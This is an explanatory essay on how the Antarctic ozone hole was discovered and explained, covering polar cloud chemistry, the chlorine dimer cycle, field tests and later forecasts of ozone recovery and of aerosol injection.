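The satellite software flagged every reading below 180 Dobson units. Before 1983 the satellite had never recorded a value below 200, and the team had calibrated its calculations only for ozone profiles close to those already known. In August 1984 the team began processing the data for October 1983 and noticed a large increase in flagged readings. The scientists suspected a faulty sensor, so they compared the readings with the only current Antarctic ground data they had, from the South Pole station. That station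 had reported about 300 units, so the satellite readings appeared wrong.

The South Pole figure was wrong. In 1986 the group responsible for it announced that its readings from October to December 1983 were invalid because they had been taken on the wrong channels of the instrument. Even without this correction, the satellite team was confident enough in its own data by December 1984 to submit a summary for a conference in Prague the following August. The British paper came out three months before the conference.

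Farman was more critical. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment below Schmidt's article, he said NASA had been flagging about 70 percent of the October data "but no-one was looking at it". That does not fit the team's account or the 1984 conference summary. Schmidt's article also reproduces a letter the British group sent to NASA in October 1983, and the reply, so the two organizations had been in contact well before either published.

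Japanese scientists had an even earlier warning when their Syowa station recorded only about 200 Dobson units of ozone in October 1982. Shigeru Chubachi presented the result at a meeting in Halkidiki, Greece, in 1984, but according to a World Meteorological Organization chronology, its significance was recognized only the next year. Another reader of Schmidt's article recalls that scientists at the meeting told Chubachi to check his calibration.

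Doubting the instrument was reasonable, especially when a ground station seemed to contradict the satellite. The forecasts also gave scientists no reason to expect low ozone in Antarctica. If a model had predicted a large spring loss there, the flagged readings would have looked like possible confirmation, and someone would probably have questioned the South Pole data sooner.

### Why reactions between gases could not make a hole

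Balloon measurements placed most of the ozone loss between about 12 and 25 kilometers, in the thickest part of the ozone layer, whereas existing models predicted that chlorine would do the most damage near 40 kilometers. By 1987, more than half of the spring ozone column was disappearing, and losses reached 95 percent at some heights between 15 and 20 kilometers, according to *Antarctic Ozone Changes*, a chapter of an international review of ozone trends.

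The theory also gave no reason to expect unusual ozone loss over Antarctica. CFCs last long enough for winds to spread them around the world, and Solomon notes that the air above the South Pole contains nearly as much total chlorine as the air above industrial regions. In the polar lower stratosphere, reactions between gases leave almost all of this chlorine in hydrochloric acid and chlorine nitrate. Calculations that included only these reactions gave just 10 parts per trillion or so of ClO near 20 kilometers.

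Even active chlorine would have destroyed little ozone through the usual cycle, because the cycle's second step, ClO + O, needs free oxygen atoms. Ultraviolet light produces these atoms, but little of it gets through in early spring, when the sun is barely above the Antarctic horizon and its light has to cross a lot of air and ozone.

Rowland worked out how fast the missing chemistry had to be. Antarctic air at these heights starts the spring with up to 4 trillion ozone molecules per cubic centimeter and loses about 100 billion of them a day. If ClO makes up one part per billion of the air, there are about 2 billion ClO molecules in the same volume. Each must therefore account for

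100 billion / 2 billion = 50 ozone molecules a day,

or one every half hour, for about six weeks. With only 10 parts per trillion of ClO, each molecule would have to work a hundred times faster and remove an ozone molecule every 17 seconds. A successful explanation needed much more ClO and a cycle that could run without oxygen atoms.

### Clouds, nitrogen and the returning sun

In 1986, Solomon, Garcia and colleagues proposed in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* that the extra chlorine came from reactions on polar stratospheric clouds. In August 1911, Robert Falcon Scott had described in his Antarctic diary a brilliant iridescent cloud that appears to have been one of these. McCormick and co-workers published satellite observations of the clouds in 1982 and named them. Over Antarctica, the clouds appeared from June to late September in air colder than about 200 kelvin, at heights of 12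 to 25 kilometers, where ozone was also disappearing.

Several groups took about two years to assemble the full explanation, which begins with the Antarctic winter vortex. Air inside the vortex spends months in darkness, losing heat to space and mixing little with the warmer air outside. At about −78°C, nitric acid and water begin to condense into small particles, and five or six degrees below that, water ice forms too. The Arctic vortex is usually warmer and less stable because mountains and the arrangement of land and sea in the north create more atmospheric waves that disturb it.

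**Chlorine leaves its reservoirs.** The cloud particles provide surfaces for reactions that hardly happen between gases:

- HCl + ClONO2 → Cl2 + HNO3
- H2O + ClONO2 → HOCl + HNO3
- HOCl + HCl → Cl2 + H2O

The chlorine gas (Cl2) escapes into the air, while the nitric acid stays in the particles. The second and third reactions together have the same result as the first.

**Nitrogen leaves the gas.** Chlorine freed in this way would soon return to chlorine nitrate if there were enough nitrogen dioxide. But the clouds remove that as well. In the dark, nitrogen oxides combine to form N2O5, which reacts with water on the particles:

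- N2O5 + H2O → 2 HNO3

In 1986 two groups, one including Crutzen, suggested that the cloud particles contained solid nitric acid. A group led by Toon added that the larger particles could fall and carry nitrogen out of that part of the stratosphere. Chlorine nitrate, the reservoir whose inclusion had halved the CFC forecast in 1976, therefore became a source of active chlorine in the clouds over Antarctica, and the clouds then removed the nitrogen needed to re-form it.

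When sunlight returns to the vortex, it quickly splits Cl2, and the chlorine atoms react with ozone to make ClO. Ozone over Halley fell in September because that is mainly when the vortex has both sunlight and air cold enough for clouds. In midwinter most of the vortex is dark, and by late spring the air is too warm.

**ClO reacts with itself.** Solomon and colleagues had emphasized a cycle that begins when ClO reacts with HO2, but it could not destroy enough ozone early enough in spring. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina proposed a much faster one. Two ClO molecules join to form a dimer, Cl2O2, and sunlight splits it:

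- 2 × (Cl + O3 → ClO + O2)
- ClO + ClO + M → Cl2O2 + M
- Cl2O2 + sunlight → Cl + ClO2
- ClO2 + M → Cl + O2 + M
- net: 2 O3 → 3 O2

Both chlorine atoms come out free, and no step needs an oxygen atom. If sunlight splits each dimer soon after it forms, the speed of the cycle depends on how often two ClO molecules meet. Each dimer accounts for two ozone molecules, so ozone disappears at the rate

2 k [ClO]² [M].

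The cycle's rate depends on the square of the ClO concentration, so a hundredfold increase in ClO makes the cycle ten thousand times faster. At the 10 parts per trillion that models gave for the polar lower stratosphere, the cycle would have been negligible even if modelers had included it.

The rates of the dimer reactions were uncertain at first, but laboratory studies soon supported the cycle. A dispute over one step arose in 2007. Solomon attributes about 75 percent of the ozone loss in the hole to the dimer cycle. Roughly another 20 percent comes from a cycle in which ClO reacts with BrO, which frees both chlorine and bromine without needing a free oxygen atom.

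### Three explanations for the same loss

In 1986 the cloud theory had two serious rivals. The existing CFC forecasts might still be sound if the hole had a natural cause, but if chlorine reacting on clouds was responsible, the models lacked a whole class of reactions.

Some scientists proposed that air motions caused the loss. When sunlight returns to the cold polar stratosphere, it might heat the air enough to make it rise. Air from the lower atmosphere, which contains little ozone, would then replace some of the ozone-rich air above it, so ozone levels could fall without any ozone being destroyed. If this were happening, gases that come from the ground, such as nitrous oxide, should be more plentiful than usual inside the vortex, and instruments should detect rising air.

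Callis and Natarajan attributed the ozone hole to solar activity. The sun had been very active around 1980, which could have produced extra nitrogen oxides in the upper atmosphere that then destroyed ozone through Crutzen's cycle. The proton burst of 1972 had already shown that the sun could reduce ozone in this way. If they were right, levels of NO and NO2 over Antarctica would be high, and ozone losses would be greater at higher altitudes.

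The chlorine theory, by contrast, required NO and NO2 to be scarce, because otherwise they would lock ClO back into chlorine nitrate. It also required about a hundred times as much ClO near 20 kilometers as gas-phase chemistry allowed, and less hydrochloric acid than usual. All three theories could explain a low ozone column in October, so more measurements of the column alone would not have shown which theory was right, just as they could not have decided between Hunt and Crutzen.

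Evidence against the solar theory was already in print. In 1978 the atmospheric scientist John Noxon reported a steep drop in NO2 toward the poles, which became known as the Noxon cliff. In 1984 McKenzie and Johnston found low NO2 over the far south. The ozone loss was also at the wrong height for a solar cause.

The gas-phase models had disagreed with Noxon's measurements for years. A similar discrepancy led Wofsy and Logan to warn in 1982 of a major defect in the models. Solomon argues that scientists might have predicted the ozone hole if they had understood the Noxon cliff better. The cliff was a clue that the models lacked a process. But even a scientist who traced it to the reaction of N2O5 on particles would still have needed the dimer cycle and the reaction that frees chlorine to calculate a hole.

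Antarctic springs became colder as ozone fell, mainly because air with less ozone absorbs less sunlight. The cooling could be misread as evidence that a change in the weather had caused the hole, but it came after the September losses. Solomon reports that scientists found little or no cooling in winter, before those losses.

### Testing the explanations in the vortex

In 1986, American scientists made their first expedition to McMurdo Station in Antarctica to study the ozone hole. They measured the microwaves that ClO emits and found about one part per billion of the gas in the lower stratosphere, roughly a hundred times the amount predicted from gas-phase reactions alone. Separate measurements using visible light showed a similar excess of OClO, another active form of chlorine.

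Measurements of hydrochloric acid helped to rule out air movement alone as the explanation. The researchers compared it with hydrogen fluoride, which also comes from CFCs but does not take part in the cloud reactions. They found unusually little hydrochloric acid relative to hydrogen fluoride, as the cloud theory required. If air from elsewhere had merely replaced the air over McMurdo, the two acids should have changed together.

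In August and September 1987 a larger expedition flew from Punta Arenas in southern Chile. It used a DC-8 and an ER-2, a high-altitude research aircraft that could carry instruments into the vortex at about 18 kilometers. Anderson and co-workers measured ClO directly along its path while another instrument measured ozone. Rowland describes three flights:

| Date in 1987 | ClO inside the vortex | Ozone inside the vortex |
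|---|---|---|
| August 23 | Rose sharply on entry | Little different from outside |
| September 16 | High, with many rises and falls | Low, with opposite rises and falls |
| September 21 | High | About 80 percent lower than a month before |

The September 16 flight produced the most striking pattern. The edge of the vortex was ragged that day, so the aircraft passed repeatedly between air inside the vortex and air outside it. Almost every time ClO rose, ozone fell. This was strong evidence of a link, but the two kinds of air differed in many ways, and the air inside could in principle have contained more ClO and less ozone without one causing the other.

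The August flight made that much less likely. The sun had only just returned, and the air inside the vortex already had high ClO but still had its ozone, so the active chlorine was there before the loss. There was also enough ClO to explain the loss. Solomon reports that with about 1 to 1.3 parts per billion of ClO, the known cycles could remove virtually all the ozone near 20 kilometers in 40 to 60 days, which broadly matches what balloons had recorded.

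Other measurements contradicted the two rival theories. Measurements of nitrous oxide and other long-lived gases showed that air inside the vortex was sinking, so rising air could not have caused the hole. An instrument on the ER-2 found very little nitric oxide, but the solar theory required a great deal. The aircraft also found that air with high ClO had lost both water and nitrogen compounds, as expected if cloud particles grow large enough to fall. Particles collected from the clouds contained nitric acid.

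These tests were stronger than most of those available in the 1970s, when natural variation could hide the effects forecasters were looking for. In Antarctica, the theories predicted ClO levels that differed by a factor of a hundred, and even different directions of air movement, so the measurements did not have to be very precise. But most of this work came after the hole had appeared, so the expeditions showed which explanation was right but could not improve the earlier forecasts.

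The same flights also help explain why the hole developed when it did. Rowland points out that the atmosphere's total chlorine stayed below 1.3 parts per billion until the early 1970s. Before then, even all of that chlorine together could not have produced the highest ClO levels that the ER-2 measured. Polar clouds had been forming for much longer, but they had less chlorine to activate. Because the rate of the dimer cycle depends on the square of the ClO concentration, ozone loss was lower by an even larger factor than ClO.

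### A known reaction without a rate

Laboratory chemists already knew of the central cloud reaction, between HCl and chlorine nitrate (ClONO2). In 1984, Rowland's co-worker Sato had found that it went very fast in glass vessels, even after the experimenters coated the walls with materials that normally discourage surface reactions. The reaction of chlorine nitrate with water was also very fast in these vessels. Such wall reactions could spoil experiments meant to measure reactions between gases. They also raised the question of what might happen on particles in the stratosphere.

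Rowland reports that modelers tried these reactions in 1984 and found that they could greatly increase the ozone loss. The result did not change the standard forecasts. Nobody knew whether ice or other stratospheric particles would behave like the walls of a vessel, and the rate panels had no measured value to recommend. Johnston and colleagues therefore listed the reactions among the chemistry their 1985 forecasts left out.

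The missing number was the reaction efficiency, γ, the fraction of collisions with a surface that lead to a reaction. By Rowland's account, the conventional view put it between one in a million and one in a hundred thousand, too low to matter. The average time a molecule survives before reacting on a particle is

τ = 4 / (γ v A),

where v is the average speed of the molecule and A is the surface area of the particles in each unit volume of air. At Antarctic temperatures a molecule of chlorine nitrate moves at about 200 meters per second. Suppose that each cubic centimeter of air contains one particle a thousandth of a millimeter across. At the assumed efficiencies, chlorine nitrate would last between 20 and 200 years before reacting on the cloud. The winter is far too short for that.

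In 1987 two laboratory groups, one led by Mario Molina and the other by Margaret Tolbert, tested the reactions on ice and found that they took place readily. The efficiencies were between 0.01 and 0.1, at least a thousand times higher than conventionally assumed. In the same example, the survival time falls to between 18 hours and a week, so a cloud that lasts for part of the winter can convert most of the available reservoir. As with HO2 + NO ten years earlier, a laboratory measurement replaced an indirect guess, but this correction was far larger.

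The omission of the surface reactions is better described as a failure to measure a process than a failure to imagine one. Chemists had written down the equations and seen the reactions happen, and a satellite instrument had detected the clouds, but they had no value for γ on ice. Molina and Rowland had acknowledged as early as 1974 that they were ignoring particles for lack of data. The standard models left the reactions out, which in effect set γ to zero with no error range.

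Since γ cannot be below 0 or above 1, forecasters could instead have run a model with each of those values and published both results. The range would have been very wide, but laboratories could have seen from it which measurement to make first. Rowland's 1984 result was a step in this direction. But chemists can write down many reactions that might occur on some surface. If forecasters gave every one its maximum possible rate, the range would be too wide to be useful, and most of the extremes would turn out to be wrong.

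In this case there were good reasons to take the possibility seriously. The reaction was fast on several laboratory surfaces, observers had reported widespread polar clouds, and the models had too much NO2 in the polar winter. But this evidence was spread across different specialties. In the interview quoted below Schmidt's article, Farman called the episode a worrying example of "how compartmentalised science can get". He said the theoretical chemists had little idea what the real Antarctic atmosphere was like, and included himself among those who should have thought to look there.

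The dimer cycle was closer to a true unknown. Solomon describes it as previously unrecognized, and the 1985 assessment had reported no important new catalytic cycle since the previous assessment. A forecaster who added the cloud reactions in 1985, even with the right efficiency, would have calculated too little ozone loss in September. Actual losses could have exceeded the maximum in such a forecast, because the model would have included the release of chlorine but not the main cycle by which that chlorine destroyed ozone.

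## 1988 to 2026: surface chemistry everywhere, and how later forecasts have held up

The Antarctic expeditions of 1986 and 1987 showed that the models lacked reactions on polar clouds. They did not settle whether the models were also missing something over Europe and North America, where the stratosphere is rarely cold enough for such clouds. In March 1988 the International Ozone Trends Panel, a large group of scientists that NASA and other agencies had assembled to recheck the records, reported that ozone was falling there too, and faster than the models calculated.

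### Winter losses in the north

The panel looked for trends in each month separately, whereas earlier statistical studies had mostly looked for a single year-round trend. It first corrected the stations' records and allowed for the sun's 11-year cycle and a natural oscillation in tropical winds. Between 1969 and 1986, the winter ozone column shrank by 2.3 percent between 30 and 39°N, 4.7 percent between 40 and 52°N, and 6.2 percent between 53 and 64°N. For the same years, most of the panel's two-dimensional models gave winter losses of 0.8 to 2.0 percent.

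Three independent groups then reanalyzed the data with other statistical methods. WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989) reports that they found average winter losses of 3.2 to 4.0 percent, compared with the panel's 4.4 percent, and no significant trend in summer. The reanalyses confirmed the winter loss, which was still about twice what the models could explain.

Isaksen and colleagues, who wrote the panel's chapter on models, had already concluded that one-dimensional models could not predict even the global average change in ozone. Their two-dimensional runs left out polar cloud chemistry and the particles from volcanic eruptions, such as El Chichón's in Mexico in 1982. They thought these omissions were probably an important source of error.

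The height of the losses was more informative. Near 40 kilometers, where every model since 1974 had predicted the largest percentage loss, ten ground stations recorded a decline of 4.8 ± 3.1 percent between 1977 and 1987, somewhat less than the theory predicted. Satellite and balloon data also suggested a decline at 25 kilometers and below, where models with only gas-phase reactions predicted none. In 1989, WMO could not say whether the models lacked a process or the sparse measurements were unrepresentative.

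### N2O5 on sulfuric acid droplets

Johnston and colleagues had listed a candidate in 1985. The reaction that turns N2O5 into nitric acid on polar clouds might also take place in sulfuric acid droplets, which float in the lower stratosphere at all latitudes and in all seasons. N2O5 forms from nitrogen dioxide in two steps:

- NO2 + O3 → NO3 + O2
- NO2 + NO3 + M → N2O5 + M

N2O5 builds up only at night, because sunlight destroys NO3 within seconds. The next day's sunlight splits N2O5 and returns the nitrogen to its active forms. If droplets are present, some of the N2O5 instead becomes nitric acid, which takes weeks to release its nitrogen.

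Around 1990, laboratory experiments showed that about one in ten collisions between N2O5 and a droplet leads to a reaction, at almost any temperature in the lower stratosphere. N2O5 molecules move at about 210 meters per second, and the droplets in a cubic centimeter of ordinary air have a total surface of roughly one square micrometer. With these values, the formula used for polar clouds, τ = 4/(γvA), gives a survival time of about two days. A single night converts only about a tenth of the N2O5 to nitric acid, but the effect accumulates because the acid lasts so long.

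A lower NO2 level leaves more chlorine active. The ratio of chlorine nitrate to ClO is proportional to NO2. If there are 19 molecules of chlorine nitrate for each one of ClO, halving the NO2 halves the ratio to 9.5, and the share of ClO in the pair rises from 5 percent to 9.5 percent. With less NO, more HO2 also reacts with ozone. The droplets therefore made chlorine more destructive in the lower stratosphere, where the Trends Panel had found losses that the models missed. When modelers added the reaction, their calculated losses at middle latitudes moved closer to the measurements.

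### Pinatubo

In 1989 the WMO warned that chlorine reactions on sulfate particles could be especially important just after a volcanic eruption. In June 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put some 15 to 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere. The gas turned into sulfuric acid droplets, and in places the total surface area of such droplets increased more than twentyfold.

Instruments in New Zealand recorded a 35 to 45 percent drop in the NO2 overhead that October. Aircraft measurements in the following years showed less active nitrogen and more ClO where there were more droplets. In 1992, NASA's satellite instrument measured a global average ozone column 2 to 3 percent lower than in any earlier year of its record.

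The measurements also showed that the nitrogen effect has a limit. With twenty times the surface area, N2O5 survives for less than three hours, and the droplets convert nearly all that forms in a night. Adding surface beyond that converts little more, because the reaction of NO2 with ozone in the gas limits how fast N2O5 forms. This limit followed from rates that laboratories had already measured, and aircraft data agreed with it.

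The eruption was a good test of the nitrogen chemistry but a weaker test of the ozone forecast, because the droplets also warmed the tropical stratosphere and changed its winds, which moved ozone around. Southern middle latitudes had plenty of droplets but no comparable drop in ozone, which researchers later attributed to unusual air motion. In models, the same eruption in the low-chlorine air of a century ago slightly increases ozone, because it suppresses the nitrogen cycle without activating much chlorine.

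### Aircraft once more

By this time the United States was studying a new supersonic airliner, and the droplet reaction changed the forecast for its exhaust. Droplets turn much of the added nitrogen oxide into nitric acid. They also reduce nitrogen's role in natural ozone destruction, so the remaining nitrogen oxide does more to limit ozone loss from chlorine and hydrogen radicals.

The international assessment of 1994 considered 500 aircraft flying at 2.4 times the speed of sound and emitting 15 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilogram of fuel. Two-dimensional models that included the droplet reaction calculated an average ozone loss of 0.3 to 1.8 percent in the Northern Hemisphere, and some calculated a slight gain for cleaner engines. Earlier models without the reaction had calculated losses several times as large for similar fleets.

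A forecast near zero, with an uncertain sign, resembles the results of 1978, but this time there was direct evidence for the chemistry behind it. In May 1993 Paul Wennberg and co-workers flew instruments on the ER-2 that measured hydroxyl, HO2, NO, NO2, ClO and BrO together in the lower stratosphere. From these measurements they calculated how fast each chemical family was destroying ozone. The reaction of HO2 with ozone accounted for nearly half of the loss, chlorine and bromine for about a third, and NO2 for less than a fifth. Ozone disappeared more slowly in air with more nitrogen oxides, though extra droplets still in the air from Pinatubo exaggerated this pattern somewhat. Nitrogen oxides remain the main catalyst higher up, where Crutzen had placed their greatest effect.

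In 1994 the ER-2 also crossed the exhaust of a Concorde near New Zealand. The nitrogen oxides matched the values from engine tests on the ground, but the exhaust contained far more small particles than expected, apparently sulfuric acid from sulfur in the fuel. A large fleet with similar exhaust would add considerably to the surface area provided by natural droplets. The exhaust might therefore do its main damage through sulfur, which the forecasts of the 1970s had not included.

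### Error bars with surface reactions included

In 1999 David Considine and co-workers at NASA's Goddard center repeated the Monte Carlo exercise with a two-dimensional model that included surface reactions. They simulated the years 1970 to 1995 in 419 runs, each with a different set of coefficients for gas reactions, breakdown by sunlight and surface reactions. The calculated trend in global ozone had a one-sigma uncertainty of 46 percent. With the recommended coefficients, the model's trend differed from the trend measured by satellite by 34 percent, a mismatch that errors in the coefficients could explain.

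That is a weak success, since a model with such wide error bars is hard to contradict. Considine and co-workers reached the same conclusion and applied a stricter test, comparing the model with observations of how the trend varies with latitude and season. The mismatch was many times larger than uncertainty in the coefficients could explain, so something was wrong with the model's structure. The Monte Carlo runs could thus separate structural uncertainty from uncertainty in the coefficients, at least when a structural fault left a pattern that no choice of coefficients would produce.

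### The dimer dispute of 2007

The ozone hole seemed well explained until 2007, when Francis Pope and co-workers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published a new measurement of the ClO dimer. They calculated that sunlight in the polar vortex splits the dimer about six times more slowly than the recommended value implied. Markus Rex, a German specialist in polar ozone, told *Nature* that the new rate would leave at least 60 percent of the polar loss without a known mechanism.

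The dimer absorbs most strongly near 245 nanometers, but ozone and oxygen higher up remove that light before it reaches the polar lower stratosphere. The dimer there is split by light above 300 nanometers, which it absorbs only weakly. Laboratory samples also contain chlorine gas, which absorbs at the same wavelengths, so experimenters have to estimate how much of the absorption is due to chlorine and subtract it. Pope's group collected the dimer in a cold trap and recorded its spectrum as the trap slowly warmed. Their samples were unusually pure, which made the result hard to dismiss.

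Field scientists could test it without any new experiment. In cold, sunlit air, dimers form about as fast as sunlight splits them:

k [ClO]² [M] = J [Cl2O2], and so J/k = [M] [ClO]² / [Cl2O2].

An instrument on the ER-2 aircraft had measured ClO and its dimer in the Arctic winter of 1999 to 2000. It heated the air to break the dimer into ClO, then measured the extra ClO. The ratio of the two gases fitted the older values of J. If J were six times smaller, there should have been six times as much dimer for the same amount of ClO. A smaller k could have reconciled the smaller J with the measurements, but it would have slowed the cycle even further.

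The new measurement cast more doubt on forecasts than on the explanation of losses that had already happened. As long as few dimers fall apart on their own, the cycle destroys ozone at the rate 2k[ClO]²[M], which contains no J. Anyone who takes ClO from aircraft measurements, as scientists did after the 1987 flights, therefore gets nearly the same ozone loss with either value of J. But a model that has to calculate ClO would, with the new value, store too much chlorine in the dimer and destroy too little ozone.

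In 2009 Randolph Kawa and co-workers at Goddard used Monte Carlo runs to find out how much the dimer mattered. They simulated parcels of air moving through the Antarctic and Arctic vortices while varying all the rates within their laboratory errors. Most of the wide spread in calculated ozone loss came from uncertainty in how fast sunlight breaks up the dimer. Runs with the recommended rates agreed with balloon and satellite data even when the team halved the error assigned to the dimer. Runs with Pope's values always fell outside those narrower limits.

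New laboratory methods then avoided the impurity problem. A group in Taiwan led by Jim Lin sent a beam of dimer molecules through laser light at 308 and 351 nanometers and used a mass spectrometer to count how many disappeared. Chlorine gas has a different mass, so the spectrometer could distinguish it from the dimer. The group reported in 2009 that the dimer absorbs enough light to account for the observed ozone loss, and other laboratories soon agreed. Pope's group had apparently subtracted too much when correcting for the remaining chlorine gas.

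A surprising measurement of one reaction rate changed the forecasts sharply in 1977, and another did so in 1980. The standard forecasts did not change in 2007, because researchers could compare the new value with measurements of ClO, its dimer and ozone in the air where the reaction takes place. They could not check the HO2 + NO rate this way in 1977, because there were no measurements of hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere.

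### Forecasts of recovery

Nobody can now check the old steady-state forecasts for CFCs, because governments phased the gases out. Total chlorine in the lower atmosphere peaked at about 3.7 parts per billion in the early 1990s and never reached the 8 or 15 parts per billion for which modelers had calculated ozone losses. Since then the main question has been when ozone will return to its 1980 level.

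WMO had a partial answer as early as 1989. If all emissions of CFCs and related gases stopped by 2000, chlorine would fall to about 1.9 parts per billion by 2060, roughly low enough for Antarctic ozone to approach its natural state. The real phase-out was slower and less complete, but the dates in later international assessments are not very different:

| Assessment | Return of Antarctic ozone to its 1980 level |
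|---|---|
| 2002 | About the middle of the century |
| 2006 | 2060 to 2075 |
| 2018 | The 2060s |
| 2022 | Around 2066 |

The largest change came in 2006. Scientists had found that more CFCs remained in old equipment and foam than they had assumed, and that air over Antarctica has spent longer in the stratosphere, so it responds later to a fall in emissions. Neither correction involved the reactions that destroy ozone. Outside Antarctica, WMO cites the 2022 assessment's recovery dates of about 2045 for the Arctic and 2040 for everywhere else, provided that current policies continue.

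More recent surprises have also come from emissions. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 was declining more slowly than expected because factories were making it again, largely in eastern China. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, a modeling study from 2019, found that the extra gas released up to then had hardly any effect on ozone. If factories had put much larger amounts into foam, which leaks the gas slowly, recovery would be delayed by about two years.

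A bigger correction concerns chemicals that factories use up in making other products. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting gases, does not restrict them. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, explain that negotiators had assumed only 0.5 percent of these chemicals would escape. The true share is about 3.6 percent, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), and use of the chemicals grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. At current rates the leaks would delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11, until about 2073. This date is later than 2040 probably because it marks the return of chlorine and bromine to their 1980 levels. Ozone itself can recover sooner because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the destruction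 of ozone there.

### What the measurements show so far

NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) reports that concentrations of the controlled gases are falling. Ozone in the upper stratosphere has responded much as models predicted, increasing at middle latitudes by about 2 percent per decade since 2000. Part of that increase comes from cooling by carbon dioxide. Outside Antarctica, the total ozone column remains about 2 percent below its pre-1980 level, and evidence that it has begun to recover is still limited.

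One reason is an unexpected decline in ozone in the lower stratosphere over the populated parts of the world, which VOA reported among the assessment's findings. Most models do not reproduce it. Changes in the winds are a likely cause. If so, the error is in how the models simulate winds, the part that depends least on laboratory chemistry.

Models can also pass this kind of comparison more easily than it seems. *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026) plots measured ozone beside simulations from an international group of models, after shifting every dataset to the same average over a reference period. The shift lets readers compare changes over time, but it also removes any constant error in a model's ozone level. In 1989 models still had too little ozone near 40 kilometers, and such a graph would hide that error.

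Weather affects the Antarctic ozone hole so much that individual years are nearly useless as a test of the forecasts. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its peak deficit was 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area in 48 years of records, averaging 9.6 million square miles between September 7 and October 13. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to weak atmospheric waves, which left the cold vortex unusually large. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimated that the same weather at the chlorine levels of 2000 would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger.

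Scientists have had more success by looking at September, when chemistry matters most. In 2016 Solomon and co-workers reported that September ozone had been increasing since 2000, and that the altitude and timing of the increase matched what models calculate for falling chlorine. October ozone depends more on when the vortex breaks up. Other influences remain, including volcanic eruptions, wildfire smoke and solar activity, which *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes* lists alongside temperature and wind.

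The executive summary of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has been published, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

Forecasts of ozone recovery have been much steadier than the depletion forecasts of the 1970s, partly because the chemistry is better. Models now include the surface reactions, and researchers have checked them against simultaneous measurements of the main radicals. But the question is also easier. Forecasters in 1979 had to calculate how the atmosphere would respond to several times the existing chlorine, which nobody had observed, while forecasters today estimate when chlorine will fall back to a level at which people have already measured the ozone. An error in a rate coefficient affects the modelled ozone for 1980 and for 2066 in much the same way, so most of the error cancels when the two are compared to find the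 recovery date. The date still depends on how much gas people emit, how long the gas lasts, and how greenhouse gases change temperatures and winds in the meantime.

### Surfaces the stratosphere has not had before

This advantage disappears when new kinds of particles enter the stratosphere. After the Australian fires of 2019 to 2020, satellites measured large changes in chlorine gases and ozone at southern middle latitudes. Pedersen, Verbart and Keutsch (2026) write in *Reactivity of Organic Aerosol Proxies to HCl and ClONO2 Under Stratospheric Conditions* that reactions on sulfate alone cannot explain these changes. Smoke is mostly organic matter, and they note that chemists have done almost no experiments on how it reacts with chlorine reservoirs under stratospheric conditions. Satellites burning up in the atmosphere also add metals. In 2023 researchers reported aluminum and other metals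 from spacecraft in about a tenth of the larger sulfuric acid particles they sampled, but the effects on ozone are unknown.

The best-studied case is a proposal to cool the earth by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere. Sulfate, the material with the most laboratory data, would cause fairly small changes in ozone outside the polar regions, but models still disagree about them. *Stratospheric ozone projections under sulfur-based stratospheric aerosol injection* (Bednarz, Butler and colleagues, 2026) compared how three climate models simulate injections at 30°N and 30°S. Reflective, a nonprofit that works on the subject, points out that the models differ on whether the tropical ozone column would grow or shrink, by a few Dobson units either way.

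Some researchers would prefer to inject solid minerals, which might heat the stratosphere less. Vattioni, Peter and colleagues modelled alumina and calcite in *Injecting solid particles into the stratosphere could mitigate global warming* and found possible benefits but great uncertainties. The main uncertainty for ozone is the rate of the reaction ClONO2 + HCl, which also frees chlorine on polar clouds. Few measurements have been made on alumina, and extrapolating them to stratospheric conditions leaves the rate uncertain by a factor of almost 100. For an injection of five million tonnes a year, the calculated global ozone loss ranges from negligible to 9 percent, more than twice the loss from CFCs.

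In May 2026, *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (Lostier, Segev and colleagues) narrowed one part of the problem by comparing how strongly hydrochloric acid (HCl) sticks to calcite, alumina, quartz and amorphous (non-crystalline) silica. The reaction begins with HCl on the surface, so a mineral that holds little of it should free little chlorine.

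They used a Knudsen cell, a vessel at such low pressure that gas molecules hit the walls far more often than each other. Gas enters at a steady rate and leaves through a small hole, behind which a mass spectrometer counts the molecules. When the experimenters lift a plunger to uncover the powder, the signal drops from I₀ to I because the powder now takes some of the gas. The share of collisions that remove a molecule is

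γ = (I₀/I − 1) × 4Vk / (vA),

where V is the volume of the vessel, k the rate of escape through the hole, v the speed of the molecules and A the area of the powder. If the signal halves, the powder is removing gas as fast as the hole.

The amount of gas in the vessel affects the comparison greatly. A surface has a limited number of sites, and in the simplest case the share that HCl occupies is

θ = K[HCl] / (1 + K[HCl]),

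where K measures how strongly the surface holds the gas. Take two imaginary minerals with K of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹² cubic centimeters per molecule. At 10¹³ molecules of HCl per cubic centimeter, a convenient amount for a laboratory, the gas fills nearly all the sites on one and 91 percent on the other, so the minerals look alike. At the 2 × 10⁹ found at an altitude of 20 kilometers, it fills 95 percent on one and 0.2 percent on the other.

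Lostier and colleagues therefore measured HCl coverage at concentrations spanning five orders of magnitude, down to 7 × 10⁹ molecules per cubic centimeter. At stratospheric concentrations, coverage differed by a factor of about 10,000 among the four minerals, with calcite holding the most HCl and amorphous silica the least. Quartz and amorphous silica behaved quite differently, although they have the same chemical formula. From the coverage, they estimated that amorphous silica would destroy substantially less ozone than the same injection of calcite or alumina.

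Earlier models, which lacked laboratory reaction rates, had suggested that calcite could protect ozone by reacting with HCl and taking chlorine out of the air. Later experiments found that the particles take up much less acid as they age. HCl on the surface also removes chlorine only if it stays there. If chlorine nitrate can react with it, the HCl becomes a source of active chlorine.

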